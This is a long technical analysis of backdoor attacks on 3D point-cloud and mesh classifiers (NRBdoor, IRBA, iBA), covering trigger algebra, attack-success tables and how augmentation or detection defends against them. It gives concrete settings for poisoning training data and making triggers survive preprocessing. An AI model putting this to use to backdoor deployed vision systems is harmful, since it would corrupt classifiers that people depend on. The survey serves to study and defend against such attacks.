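A diagonal entry of N stretches the object along one axis. If the first diagonal entry is 0.1, x becomes 1.1x while y and z stay the same. If all three are 0.1, the object grows by 10% in every direction, and normalisation undoes the change.

A single number off the diagonal shears the object. With 0.1 in the first row and second column, x becomes x + 0.1y, so the object leans like a pushed stack of cards. In the x–y plane, this shear splits into two parts:

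$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0.1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.05\\-0.05&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0.05\\0.05&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

When added to the identity, the first part is almost exactly a rotation of 2.9°. The second stretches the object by 5% along one diagonal of the plane and shrinks it by 5% along the other. A small shear is therefore a small rotation combined with a diagonal stretch.

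### A worked example

*Good Can Sometimes be Bad* lists the matrix it used for NRBdoor when comparing attacks:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix}1&0.1&0.2\\0&0.9&0\\0.1&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The transformation sends the point (x, y, z) to (x + 0.1y + 0.2z, 0.9y, 0.1x + z). The points (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) both lie 1.41 from the origin. The first moves to (1.2, 0, 1.1), at a distance of 1.63, and the second to (0.8, 0, −0.9), at a distance of 1.20. A rotation would have kept both distances at 1.41.

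Singular values measure this distortion in full. A matrix like K turns a ball of radius 1 into an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's three half-axes. They are the square roots of the eigenvalues of

$$K^\top K = \begin{pmatrix}1.01&0.1&0.3\\0.1&0.82&0.02\\0.3&0.02&1.04\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are about 1.339, 0.837 and 0.694, so the singular values are 1.157, 0.915 and 0.833. The trigger lengthens an object by 16% in one direction, roughly midway between the x- and z-axes, and shortens it by 9% and 17% in two other directions. The largest singular value is 1.39 times the smallest, a ratio that uniform resizing can't change.

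K also contains a rotation of about 4°, which remains after separating out the stretch. That could matter because point-cloud networks that take raw coordinates can learn a small rotation alone as a trigger. Together, the rotation and stretch move a point at distance 1 from the origin by at most 0.23, as far as a 13° rotation could.

If z is the vertical axis, the trigger would make a table's legs lean by 11° and its top slope by 6° along x. In a box whose edges follow the axes, it would change the angle between the x and z edges from 90° to 73°.

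No rotation can reproduce K, because a rotation's singular values are all 1. Nor can a rotation undo it. Applying a rotation Q after K only turns the ellipsoid, so QK has the same three singular values as K. To hide the trigger, rotation augmentation would need rotations $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ that make the poisoned and clean copies of an object coincide:

$$Q_1K = Q_2,$$

which would make K itself a rotation. Turning each object to a standard pose fails for the same reason. A rotation-invariant network offers no guarantee either, since K changes the distances and angles that such a network takes as input.

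Later papers tend to blur this difference. Ning et al. and *Information Blackhole* both group NRBdoor with the orientation trigger and call such triggers vulnerable to preprocessing. Rotation augmentation removes the orientation trigger, but it could remove only the 4° turn from K.

### How the attacker chooses a matrix

Fan and colleagues find the trigger matrix by trial and error. The attacker fixes a total amount of noise, γ, divides it into units of 0.1, and adds the units one at a time to the nine cells of an empty matrix, with probabilities meant to favour the off-diagonal cells. The attacker repeats this to produce 20 candidate matrices. In each of five rounds, the attacker picks a candidate at random, poisons 5% of the training set with it, trains the network briefly and records the ASR. The candidate with the highest ASR becomes the trigger.

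With γ = 0.4, there are four units and 9⁴ = 6,561 ways to place them one after another. The order doesn't affect the result, so there are only 495 distinct matrices. The search tries at most five of them, which seems to be enough. For MeshCNN, a mesh network, the ASR was 85% with one round, 91.35% with three and 100% with five.

Fan and colleagues also report that the ASR rose from 80% to 100% as they increased the pool from 5 candidates to 20. They attribute the rise to the greater variety, but that explanation doesn't fit the procedure well. If the number of rounds stayed at five, the attacker tested about as many matrices with the small pool as with the large one. The rise is more likely due to chance in which matrices were tested.

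Fan and colleagues also assume an attacker who can change only the training data, yet their search algorithm takes the victim's network as an input. An attacker without that network would have to use a substitute, and Fan and colleagues do not report whether a matrix chosen on one network works on another. The scoring step uses the same test data as the final evaluation, which slightly inflates the results.

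### The noise measure

Fan and colleagues use γ to measure how conspicuous a trigger is. As printed, with $R_n = I + N$, it is

$$\gamma = \sum_{i,j}\big(R_n[i,j] - I[i,j]\big).$$

The terms keep their signs, so an increase in one entry cancels a decrease in another. The table compares this sum with one that uses absolute values.

| Change to the object | γ as printed | With absolute values |
|---|---|---|
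| Stretch x by 50% and shrink y by 50% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Turn by 10° about the vertical axis | −0.03 | 0.38 |
| Enlarge by 10% in every direction | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Apply the matrix K above | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The formula as printed gives a drastic distortion a score of zero, the same as an unchanged object, and gives a rotation a negative score. Fan and colleagues' general objective also rewards low noise through a term 1/γ, which is undefined when the score γ is zero and negative when γ is below zero.

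The error is harmless in the search, because the algorithm as printed only adds positive units, and both versions of the sum then agree. But that algorithm couldn't have produced K, which has a 0.9 on its diagonal. It couldn't produce a pure rotation either, because no entry of a rotation matrix exceeds 1 and the only rotation with three ones on its diagonal is the identity.

Taking absolute values would not fully fix the measure. The third row of the table shows a change that normalisation removes completely, yet it scores 0.3. Quite different distortions can also get the same score. Spreading four units of 0.1 over the three diagonal cells makes the largest singular value only 1.09 times the smallest, while putting two units in each of two mirrored off-diagonal cells, such as row 1, column 2 and row 2, column 1, makes it 1.5 times the smallest. It would be more informative to report this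 ratio and give the angle of the turn separately.

### Results on meshes and point clouds

Fan and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data and adjusted γ by hand for each combination of network and dataset. Manifold40 is a version of ModelNet40 with repaired meshes, and the ModelNet40 rows give results for point clouds. Accuracy and ASR are percentages.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, backdoored model | ASR | γ |
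|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes | MeshCNN | 92.16 | 92.56 | 100 | 0.4 |
| Cubes | SubdivNet | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.9 |
| Cubes | MeshWalker | 98.60 | 98.48 | 100 | 0.4 |
| Manifold40 | MeshNet | 88.40 | 91.00 | 100 | 0.9 |
| Manifold40 | SubdivNet | 91.22 | 91.02 | 99.13 | 0.8 |
| Manifold40 | MeshWalker | 90.5 | 89.79 | 97.22 | 0.9 |
| Shrec16 | MeshCNN | 98.60 | 97.50 | 98.82 | 2.2 |
| Shrec16 | MeshNet | 90 | 86.67 | 96.72 | 1.2 |
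| Shrec16 | DiffusionNet | 100 | 100 | 86.66 | 2.0 |
| ModelNet40 | PointNet | 89.20 | 84.15 | 97.4 | 0.5 |
| ModelNet40 | PointNet++ | 90.70 | 89.85 | 99.27 | 0.9 |
| ModelNet40 | DGCNN | 92.90 | 92.03 | 97.14 | 0.4 |

On point clouds, NRBdoor's ASR is about four points above the published figures for the orientation trigger on PointNet and PointNet++, and slightly below on DGCNN. The comparison favours NRBdoor somewhat, because Fan and colleagues tuned γ for each network but took the orientation trigger's results from Li and colleagues' paper. PointNet lost five points of clean accuracy, possibly in part because the search's scoring step uses only the ASR, although its stated aim includes clean accuracy.

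*MeshCNN* (Hanocka, Hertz and colleagues, 2018) provides the most useful result for separating stretch from rotation. Its network takes five numbers for each edge of a mesh: the angle between the two adjoining faces, two angles within those faces, and two length ratios. Rotating, shifting or uniformly resizing the mesh changes none of these numbers.

Fan and colleagues tried ten random pure rotations as triggers for MeshCNN, and the ASR averaged 8.26%, ranging from 4.55% to 12.88%. They conclude that the noise is necessary and that the orientation trigger cannot backdoor mesh networks. The noise is necessary for MeshCNN, which cannot detect rotations, but the conclusion about mesh networks in general is too broad. A mesh network that takes raw vertex coordinates could presumably learn a rotation as PointNet does.

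MeshCNN cannot detect rotation, so NRBdoor's 100% ASR on it must come entirely from the non-uniform stretch or shear in the matrix. This is stronger evidence that deformation works as a trigger than the point-cloud results provide, since the network could also have used the rotation there.

The Cubes dataset, however, is an easy case for the attacker. All its objects are regular cubes, so any stretch or shear stands out. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the change is more visible on cubes than on other shapes. The attack on MeshWalker needed γ = 0.4 on Cubes but 0.9 on Manifold40, where the clean objects vary much more in their proportions, and the ASR was still lower on Manifold40.

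For MeshCNN on Cubes, the ASR rose with γ and stayed at 100% from 0.4 upwards. Clean accuracy fell when γ was below 0.3, probably because the poisoned samples then acted as label noise. With γ at 0.5, poisoning 2% of the training set was enough for an ASR of 100%.

Shrec16 was the hardest dataset. It has 30 classes with 16 training meshes each, so a 5% poisoning rate gives only 24 poisoned samples. Fan and colleagues had to raise γ as high as 2.2. They concede that the trigger is poorly hidden at such values.

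### Scaling by itself

Fan and colleagues directed the search away from the diagonal entries because they expected scaling to make a poor trigger. They argue that scaling is so common in data preparation that networks will hardly learn it. This is sound for uniform scaling, because normalisation removes it, as *MeshCNN Fundamentals* (2021) also points out. But changing one diagonal entry produces anisotropic scaling, which normalisation does not remove.

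Apparently no one has published a test of a trigger that only stretches objects along their axes. Li and colleagues' formula permits any matrix, but their additional experiments covered only rotations about other axes and other shapes for the added object. Fan and colleagues report no result for diagonal entries alone.

The nearest evidence comes from research on protecting data against unauthorised training. In *Unlearnable 3D Point Clouds*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave each class its own fixed transformation, drawn from rotations, uniform scalings, shears and twists, and applied it to every training sample in the class. PointNet trained on this data did badly on untransformed test objects. In another test, the trained model was fairly accurate when each class had the same transformation as in training, and much less accurate when they swapped the transformations between classes.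 The model had learned to predict the label from the transformation, much as a backdoored model does.

This shows that geometric transformations in general can act as shortcuts, but a backdoor is harder to plant because the attacker alters only a few per cent of the samples and the model must still learn the ordinary task from the rest. The scaling in that study was also uniform. Wang, Li and colleagues left out translation because preprocessing removes it too easily, but normalising the data afterwards would remove uniform scaling just as easily.

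An axis-aligned stretch would probably work on some objects but not others. Tables come in many proportions, so a table made 10% longer looks like another table. A round bowl stretched sideways becomes oval, and few clean bowls are oval. A stretch might therefore work on round shapes, which look the same after a rotation about their own axis. Shear should be easier to learn on furniture because it removes the right angles that nearly all clean pieces have, but this also makes it easier for people to notice.

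### Augmentation that could cover the trigger

Fan and colleagues tested random rotation and random scaling during training, with PointNet and MeshCNN as victims. They report that the ASR fell by about 5% in both cases. (It also fell only slightly under a defence from the same paper that deletes the points a network relies on most.)

For PointNet, the trigger's survival under rotation is expected from the algebra. The MeshCNN result adds little, because neither rotation nor uniform scaling changes that network's input. Any loss there would have to come from non-uniform scaling or chance. Fan and colleagues do not give the ranges or axes, or say whether each axis had its own scaling factor.

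That last detail determines whether scaling augmentation could work. Li and colleagues drew random scaling factors averaging 1 and clipped them to between 0.7 and 1.3. A single factor for the whole object never changes its proportions, so the augmentation can't reproduce a stretch. If each axis had its own factor, one axis could be scaled by up to 1.86 times as much as another, well beyond the 1.39 in K.

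Separate scaling factors for each axis would cover a trigger that stretches along the object's own axes, but not K. Stretching a box along its edges keeps its corners square, as does any later rotation, so no clean box would get K's 73° corner. The defender also has to vary the direction of the stretch. One way is to rotate each training object randomly, stretch it by a different factor along each coordinate axis, and rotate it randomly again. Another is to multiply each object by its own random matrix near the identity, which mixes stretches and shears. As with rotation, the range should extend well past the distortions the defender expects.

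The loss in accuracy may be modest. When Wang, Li and colleagues gave every training sample its own random transformation, instead of one per class, PointNet's test accuracy did not noticeably fall. But there appears to be no published test of random shear or slanted stretching against NRBdoor. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad*, which lists K, reports augmentation results only for the orientation trigger and its own attack.

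## Smooth local warps: the weighted local transformation attack

Random rotations during training keep a fixed rotation from standing out as a trigger, and random matrix transformations might do the same for a stretch or shear. Gao and colleagues wanted a trigger that augmentation would almost never reproduce by chance, so they chose the weighted local transformation (WLT), a smooth warp that no single matrix can describe. They call the attack IRBA, short for "imperceptible and robust backdoor attack".

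### A training augmentation turned into a trigger

WLT began as a way to improve classifiers. *Point Cloud Augmentation with Weighted Local Transformations* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proposed PointWOLF, a method that can turn one aeroplane into another with longer wings, which standard augmentation can't do. It picks several points on the object as anchors, gives each its own random rotation, stretch and shift, and blends these so that every part of the object mostly follows the nearest anchors. PointWOLF raised PointNet++'s accuracy on ScanObjectNN from 86.6% to 89.7%, and on the hardest version of that dataset from 79.4% to 84.1%.

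Those gains suggest that a moderately warped chair still looks enough like a chair to serve as training data. A warp used as an inconspicuous trigger must also keep the chair looking like a chair.

IRBA uses a simpler warp than PointWOLF. All its anchors share one rotation and one scaling factor, which is the same along every axis, and there is no shift. IRBA also always uses all three axes to measure the distance to an anchor, whereas PointWOLF sometimes ignores one or two, which lets it imitate twists and shears.

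### From anchors to a warped shape

The attacker warps a cloud in three steps.

1. Farthest-point sampling chooses the anchors. It starts from a random point of the cloud, adds the point farthest from it, then the point farthest from both, and so on until there are W anchors spread over the object. Gao and colleagues use 16.
2. The attacker rotates and scales the whole cloud about each anchor in turn, which gives W transformed copies. About the anchor $a_j$, a point x goes to $RS(x - a_j) + a_j$. Here R turns the cloud by the same angle α about each of the three axes in succession, and S multiplies all distances by s.
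3. The attacker averages the W copies of each point. The copy made about anchor $a_j$ gets a weight proportional to $\exp(-\lVert x - a_j\rVert^2 / 2h^2)$, so nearby anchors count most. The bandwidth h sets how quickly an anchor's influence fades with distance.

Write $w_j(x)$ for these weights after dividing them by their sum, so that they add up to 1. The new position of x is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_j w_j(x)\,\big[RS(x - a_j) + a_j\big].$$

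Since every anchor has the same R and S, the sum collapses. With $a(x) = \sum_j w_j(x)\,a_j$ for the weighted mean of the anchors as seen from x, it becomes $\hat{x} = RS(x - a(x)) + a(x)$, and subtracting x from both sides gives

$$\hat{x} - x = (RS - I)\,(x - a(x)).$$

How far a point moves depends on its distance from a(x), the weighted mean of the anchors around it. The warp is nonlinear because this mean varies across the object. If the weights were equal everywhere, a(x) would be one fixed centre and the warp would simply rotate and enlarge the whole object.

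For example, in one dimension with anchors at 0 and 1, a bandwidth of 0.5, no rotation and a scale factor of 1.1, RS − I is 0.1. At x = 0, the anchors have raw weights of 1 and $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$. The anchors' weighted mean is 0.135/1.135 ≈ 0.119, so the point shifts by 0.1 × (0 − 0.119) ≈ −0.012.

| Position x | Weighted mean a(x) | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | −0.012 |
| 0.25 | 0.269 | −0.002 |
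| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.731 | +0.002 |
| 1 | 0.881 | +0.012 |

Scaling the whole segment by 1.1 about its middle would shift the ends by 0.05 and the quarter points by 0.025. The warp moves the ends about a quarter as far and barely moves the middle. Normalisation cancels a uniform enlargement but can't cancel the warp, because no single scaling factor would put all five points back.

### Scale and anchors: two details to check

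Anyone reproducing the attack should check the scaling factor in the journal version or the code. Gao and colleagues set it to 5, with α at 5° and h at 0.5. Read literally, this is a fivefold expansion about each anchor. Applying RS − I would then move each point by about four times its distance from its weighted mean, so a point only 0.25 away would move by about 1, the full radius of the ball that holds the object.

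The most likely explanation is that the attacker normalises the cloud after warping it. The supplement to *Point Cloud Augmentation with Weighted Local Transformations* (2021) lists scaling factors of up to 3 and states that normalisation came after the warp. Gao and colleagues mention normalising into a ball of radius 1 but do not say when. In the one-dimensional example, a factor of 5 stretches the segment from a length of 1 to 1.95. Shrinking it back to length 1 leaves the quarter point at 0.33, which is a noticeable distortion but much less than a fivefold one.

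Two results support this reading. Gao and colleagues found that warped clouds lie closer to the originals as the bandwidth grows. Without later normalisation the opposite should happen, because a wide bandwidth pulls a(x) towards the centre of the object and lengthens x − a(x). *Good Can Sometimes be Bad*, which repeats the factor of 5, reports a Hausdorff distance of about 0.09 for objects that fill a cube of side 1. Even doubling those objects in size about their centres would have moved their outer faces by 0.5.

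(That replication may not use quite the same trigger. A bandwidth of 0.5 is half the width of a unit cube but only a quarter of the width of a ball of radius 1, so the same number gives a broader and smoother warp in the cube.)

In their introduction, Gao and colleagues describe the anchors as fixed, but their algorithm runs farthest-point sampling again on every poisoned sample, from a random starting point. The algorithm's version is more plausible because the anchors lie on the object's surface, and a chair and a lamp have different surfaces. Two later papers, *iBA* and *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness*, also describe the trigger as specific to each sample. On this reading, the attacker fixes only R, S, the bandwidth and the number of anchors, so warping the same chair twice gives two slightly different shapes.

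### What stays the same from sample to sample

A backdoor needs a regularity that the network can learn in training and that recurs at test time. If the anchors change with every sample, that regularity can't be a particular pattern of displacements. Gao and colleagues do not examine what it is, but if we assume a factor of 5 followed by normalisation, the displacement formula suggests two candidates.

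Thin parts become thicker relative to their length. A board of length 1 with an anchor at each end shows why, if we ignore the rotation. Its length behaves like the segment in the example and grows to 1.95. Across its thickness, both anchors have almost the same coordinate, so a(x) barely changes from one face to the other and the thickness grows by the full factor of 5. After normalisation, the board's ratio of thickness to length is about 2.6 times what it was. The numbers would differ for a real table with 16 anchors, but any thin part that is well separated from the rest should thicken in this way, wherever the anchors fall.

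The warp also turns the object as a whole. Three successive turns of 5° about the three axes amount to one turn of 8.8° about a diagonal axis. For points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, with many anchors and a bandwidth of 0.5, the weighted mean works out at a(x) ≈ 0.75x, and so

$$\hat{x} \approx 0.75\,x + 1.25\,Rx.$$

The sphere doubles in size and rotates by about 5.5°, and normalisation then removes the scaling, leaving only the rotation. A compact object with a recognisable front, such as an armchair, would presumably rotate by a similar amount and also deform.

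This second candidate complicates the evidence on robustness. Vertical augmentation can't hide a turn about a diagonal axis, so part of the trigger would remain even if the warp deformed nothing. A trigger that applies R alone, without anchors or scaling, would be the natural control, but Gao and colleagues tested only one rotation trigger, the 10° turn about the vertical axis.

### Attack success with and without preprocessing

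Gao and colleagues tested IRBA on the same networks and datasets as the orientation trigger, again at a poisoning rate of 10%. Each cell in the table shows the percentage ASR without preprocessing, followed by the percentage ASR with SOR and vertical rotations of under 20°.

| Network | ModelNet10 | ModelNet40 | ShapeNetPart |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 97.0 / 90.6 | 93.2 / 83.7 | 99.2 / 98.8 |
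| PointNet++ | 98.1 / 96.6 | 95.7 / 90.2 | 99.0 / 98.8 |
| DGCNN | 98.6 / 92.5 | 94.0 / 85.1 | 98.4 / 97.0 |
| PointCNN | 90.5 / 73.3 | 94.6 / 84.2 | 95.6 / 83.8 |

Preprocessing lowers the average attack success rate from 96.2% to 89.6%. The losses are generally small, except on PointCNN, where the rate drops by an average of 13 points. The orientation trigger never exceeded 14.8% under the same preprocessing. Without preprocessing, the backdoored models were between 0.2 and 3.0 points less accurate on clean shapes than models trained on clean data.

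Other groups have reproduced the basic result, although it depends more on the poisoning rate than it appears to in Gao and colleagues' figures. *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* also poisoned 10% of ModelNet40 and got ASRs of 93.3% for PointNet, 98.3% for PointNet++ and 92.4% for DGCNN, all within three points of the original. When Ning and colleagues poisoned 5%, PointNet++ still reached 94.1%, but PointNet, DGCNN and PointCNN reached only 78% to 79%, about 15 points below the results at 10%.

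Ning and colleagues also tried two networks built on attention, the mechanism behind large language models, and these gave 69.7% and 85.3% on ModelNet40. Across their six networks and the two ModelNet datasets, IRBA did worse than the orientation trigger in nine of twelve cases. A warp that differs from sample to sample is evidently harder to learn than a fixed turn, so the attacker has to poison more data. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' own tests, where the ASR rose with the poisoning rate up to about 8% and levelled off above 95% once the rate passed 10%.

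### Adding one augmentation after another

Gao and colleagues next added preprocessing steps cumulatively for PointNet++ on ModelNet10. Ning and colleagues ran almost the same sequence for PointNet on KITTI, a set of LiDAR scans recorded from a car. Each row of the table includes all the steps above it.

| Step added | ASR, Gao and colleagues (%) | ASR, Ning and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No preprocessing | 98.1 | 74.3 |
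| SOR | 97.2 | 70.8 |
| Rotation up to 20° about one axis | 96.6 | 70.7 |
| Full-circle rotation about all three axes | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Scaling | 63.1 | 50.8 |
| Shifting | 60.4 | 46.6 |
| Dropping points | 52.1 | 39.7 |
| Jitter | 47.5 | 21.6 |

Rotation about all three axes causes the largest drop in Gao and colleagues' series, 24 points, and a similar drop of 20 points in the other series. This rotation covers every possible turn, so the drop is consistent with part of the trigger being a turn about a diagonal axis. Alternatively, the deformation may be harder for the network to recognise when objects appear in every orientation. Either way, the remaining 72.4% can't come from a turn, so the deformation alone is enough for a working backdoor. This row is better evidence for that than any test with vertical rotation.

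The last row has led to different descriptions of the attack. Gao and colleagues stress that the ASR is still at least 47.5%, well above the 9.1% of the orientation trigger under the same steps. A defender might equally say that routine augmentation, applied without any knowledge of the attack, halved the ASR while lowering clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Ning and colleagues' 21.6% makes the attack look weaker still, but their conditions were harsher. They poisoned half as much data, dropped up to 50% of the points where Gao and colleagues dropped at most 20%, and used real scans with a network on which the attack had been weak from the start.

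*Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* tested each step separately rather than cumulatively, using PointNet++ on ModelNet40. The ASR was 98.3% before any step was applied. Jitter lowered it to 90.0%, rotation of up to 10° about all three axes to 92.8%, and dropping points to 94.9%. Vertical rotation, scaling and shifting each changed it by little more than a percentage point. Jitter blurs every thin surface and so thickens it slightly, which may partly imitate the warp, though this is speculation. No single step came close to removing the backdoor, but the tests did not include the full-circle rotation that caused most of the drop in the other two series.

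### Anchors, strength and bandwidth

Gao and colleagues varied the trigger's settings one or two at a time. Fewer anchors gave a higher ASR and a more visible warp, which they attribute to more irregular deformation. This trend can't continue down to a single anchor, because a(x) is then that anchor for every point, and after normalisation the warp is just a rotation.

Larger angles and scaling factors also raised the ASR. It passed 99% when both settings were above 8 and still reached 90% with an angle of 2° and a factor of 2. At those values, the board in the earlier example would be 1.6 times as thick relative to its length, so even the mild version gives the network a fair amount to learn from.

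The ASR fell as the bandwidth grew. A very wide bandwidth gives all the anchors nearly equal weight, so the warp again approaches a plain rotation, which a defender can cover, while a very narrow one breaks the object up. In the one-dimensional example with a factor of 5 and a bandwidth of 0.1, the two halves of the segment pass through each other: the point at 0.45 follows the left anchor and lands at 2.2, while the point at 0.55 follows the right anchor and lands at −1.2.

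Gao and colleagues argue that people should not notice the warp partly because it is smooth, citing a proposition that Kim and colleagues proved. But the proposition only guarantees that the function has continuous derivatives of every order, which is also true of a warp that folds an object through itself. The supplement to *Point Cloud Augmentation with Weighted Local Transformations* shows unrealistic objects produced with two anchors and a bandwidth of 0.1. Training on such warps lowered PointNet++'s accuracy on ScanObjectNN to 76.9%, almost ten points below its accuracy with standard augmentation.

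The choice of target class hardly mattered. With three other targets per dataset, PointNet++ gave ASRs between 94.6% and 99.6%.

### When the victim augments with the same kind of warp

The central claim for IRBA is that its warp is too specific to reproduce. Gao and colleagues tested this against two versions of a defence by a victim who knows about the attack but not its settings, again using PointNet++ on ModelNet10.

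In the weaker version, the victim makes the transformed copies but averages them with equal weights. The ASR stayed between 89% and 98%, which Gao and colleagues attribute to the trigger's nonlinearity. This defence had little chance of working because equal weights make a(x) constant in the displacement formula, so the augmentation only rotates and enlarges the whole object without warping it. The test is more useful as a substitute for the missing control. If the victim builds rotations the way the attacker does, these augmentations rotate objects about nearly the same diagonal axis as the trigger, over a range wide enough to include the trigger's rotation. Since the ASR hardly changed, the deformation must activate the backdoor, and the rotation is unnecessary.

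In the stronger version, the victim applies the full warp with random settings and a bandwidth between 0.1 and 0.9. The table gives the ASR for two ranges of strength.

| Most anchors the victim uses | ASR with angles of ±5°, scaling 1–5 (%) | ASR with angles of ±10°, scaling 1–10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 88.7 | 75.9 |
| 16 | 90.1 | 65.6 |
| 8 | 90.9 | 55.4 |
| 4 | 81.3 | 60.3 |
| 2 | 90.9 | 79.8 |

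Gao and colleagues emphasise that the ASR never fell below 55.4%. They suggest that the victim can't reproduce the poisoned samples because the warp has so many unknown settings. A simple calculation supports this explanation. If the victim draws each setting uniformly from the wider range, one draw in ten has an angle within 1° of the trigger's 5°, two in nine have a scaling factor within 1 of its 5, and one in four has a bandwidth within 0.1 of its 0.5. Only about one clean sample in 180 meets all three conditions, whereas one training sample in ten is poisoned.

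The table, however, suggests that a close match isn't necessary. The lowest ASR came from a victim who never used more than 8 anchors, although the trigger has 16. The range of strengths mattered more than the number of anchors. The trigger's angle and scaling factor are exactly at the edge of the narrower range and well inside the wider one. The wider range gave the lower ASR in all five rows, by an average of 21 points. Rotation augmentation also works best when its range extends well past the trigger's angle.

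The claim is also in tension with how the attack works. If the attacker chooses new anchors for every object, the attacker can't reproduce a particular warp either, yet the backdoor works on test objects that the network has never seen. The network must be responding to something that all these warps have in common, such as thickened parts, if the guess about them is right. Augmentation only has to produce that common feature in enough correctly labelled samples, without matching the anchors or displacements. So it seems that the warp is hard to cover by accident, but that a defender who warps on purpose can cover a good deal of it.

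The wider range stopped at twice the trigger's strength and lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.5 points, so a defender may be able to use stronger warps, though how much stronger is an open question. Results from Kim and colleagues give some idea of the effect on accuracy. On ScanObjectNN, PointNet++ scored 88.8% with angles up to 15° and scaling factors up to 2, 87.6% when they doubled these ranges and 86.1% when they tripled them, against 86.6% with standard augmentation. The tripled range reaches a factor of 6 and would include the trigger's 5. Mixing each warped cloud with the original whenever the warped one was too difficult for the classifier raised accuracy at the tripled range to 88.0%.

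Gao and colleagues did not test warping together with three-axis rotation, jitter and the other steps that had lowered the ASR to 47.5% without warping. A defender would obviously try this combination, but there appears to be no published result for it. The later papers that re-ran IRBA do not report testing augmentation with WLT either, so all the evidence on WLT augmentation as a defence comes from the people who designed the attack.

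*Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* provides independent evidence on a different kind of defence. It tested PointCRT, which detects triggered inputs by corrupting a cloud to varying degrees and looking for predictions that stay suspiciously stable. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation of triggered inputs from clean ones, PointCRT scored 95.8% against IRBA and 77.8% against the orientation trigger. The robustness that protects IRBA from preprocessing seems to make its triggered inputs easier to detect. However, PointCRT works only once the backdoored model is trained, so it cannot prevent the backdoor from being implanted.

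## Deformations learned by optimisation or by a neural network

Gao and colleagues set the angle, scaling factor and bandwidth of the WLT trigger by hand. Other attacks use an optimiser or a neural network to set the deformation. *iBA* describes two early examples, MorphNet and 3TPS. MorphNet is designed for the clean-label setting and finds its trigger with an auxiliary network and repeated optimisation. 3TPS trains a thin plate spline, a smooth bend controlled by a few points, and assumes the attacker can modify the model or its training.

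Four later attacks differ both in what they learn and in how much access the attacker needs.

| Attack | What the attacker learns | What the attacker needs | Poisoning rate in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| iBA | A network that makes imperfect copies of shapes | Clean shapes to train it on | 2% |
| IBAPC | A change to the frequencies of the whole cloud | Control of the victim's training | 10% (in a replication) |
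| SPBA | A small change to frequencies, shared by many patches | Control of the victim's training | 10% |
| UAtt3D | A new arrangement of points on the surface | A substitute network | 5% |

### iBA and the folded sheet

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it into a short list of numbers. In iBA, the encoder reduces a cloud of 1,024 points to 512 numbers. The decoder starts from a flat grid of 32 × 32 points and uses those numbers to move each point to a new position in space. It does this twice, which improves the copy.

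The copy is never exact because a single sheet has to represent the whole object. It has grid-like textures and distortions, and thin parts such as table legs are reproduced poorly. To poison a sample, the attacker replaces the shape with its copy and changes the label. The trigger is the reconstruction error, which differs from object to object but always comes from the same network.

Two terms in the autoencoder's training loss, the Chamfer distance and a sliced Wasserstein distance, keep the copies close to the originals. The sliced Wasserstein distance compares how the two clouds spread their points along many directions, so it penalises bunching. The attacker needs no access to the victim's model but must pass each object through the autoencoder at test time.

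*iBA* compares the attack with IRBA at a 2% poisoning rate. The table gives the ASR in per cent. PCT is an attention-based network.

| Network | ModelNet10: iBA | IRBA | ModelNet40: iBA | IRBA | ShapeNetPart: iBA | IRBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 81.3 | 83.1 | 82.0 | 81.3 | 94.6 | 91.3 |
| PointNet++ | 100 | 92.8 | 99.7 | 95.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| DGCNN | 99.5 | 81.6 | 99.6 | 81.9 | 99.6 | 83.0 |
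| PointCNN | 100 | 76.9 | 99.8 | 77.0 | 100 | 88.0 |
| PCT | 99.1 | 75.9 | 98.8 | 74.2 | 99.7 | 84.6 |

Models with the iBA backdoor were at most 1.1 percentage points less accurate on clean shapes than clean models. On DGCNN, the attack still had a high success rate when only 1% of the data was poisoned.

PointNet is the exception, and the reason seems to be that the attack needs less accurate copies to work on it. A diffusion autoencoder, which builds a shape by removing noise step by step, copies shapes more faithfully. With it, the ASR on ModelNet10 was 97.9% for DGCNN but 4.3% for PointNet, which had in effect learned no backdoor. Dropping the Chamfer term made the copies worse and raised PointNet's ASR from 81.3% to 98.0%.

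### Spherical harmonics as a strength control

An attacker who reconstructs an image with an autoencoder can weaken the trigger by blending the copy with the original pixel by pixel. This doesn't work for point clouds, because the 500th point of the copy doesn't correspond to any particular point in the original. Without another method, the attacker has to accept whatever error the autoencoder introduces.

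iBA solves this by describing each cloud as a surface with one height in every direction from the centre, like a relief map wrapped round a globe. Spherical harmonics are a standard set of waves on a sphere. The wave of order 0 is constant, those of order 1 raise one side and lower the opposite side, and higher orders add finer ripples. Any reasonable surface of this kind is a weighted sum of them:

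$$S(\phi,\theta) = \sum_{l=0}^{100}\sum_{m=-l}^{l} c_l^m\, Y_l^m(\phi,\theta).$$

Here φ and θ give the direction, Y is a wave and c its weight. Going up to order 100 requires 101² = 10,201 weights. The attacker computes them for the original X and for the copy G(X), then mixes the two sets:

$$c_{l,t}^m = (1-t)\,c_{l,X}^m + t\,c_{l,G(X)}^m.$$

At t = 0 the result is the original and at t = 1 it is the full copy.

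Because the surface is a weighted sum of waves, mixing the weights also mixes the heights. If the original lies 0.80 from the centre in some direction and the copy 0.70, the blend at t = 0.4 lies at 0.76. The waves give a height in every direction, including directions in which only one of the clouds has a point. To place points on the blended surface, the attacker takes a share 1 − t of the original's directions and a share t of the copy's. At t = 0.4, about 614 points use the original's directions and 410 use the copy's.

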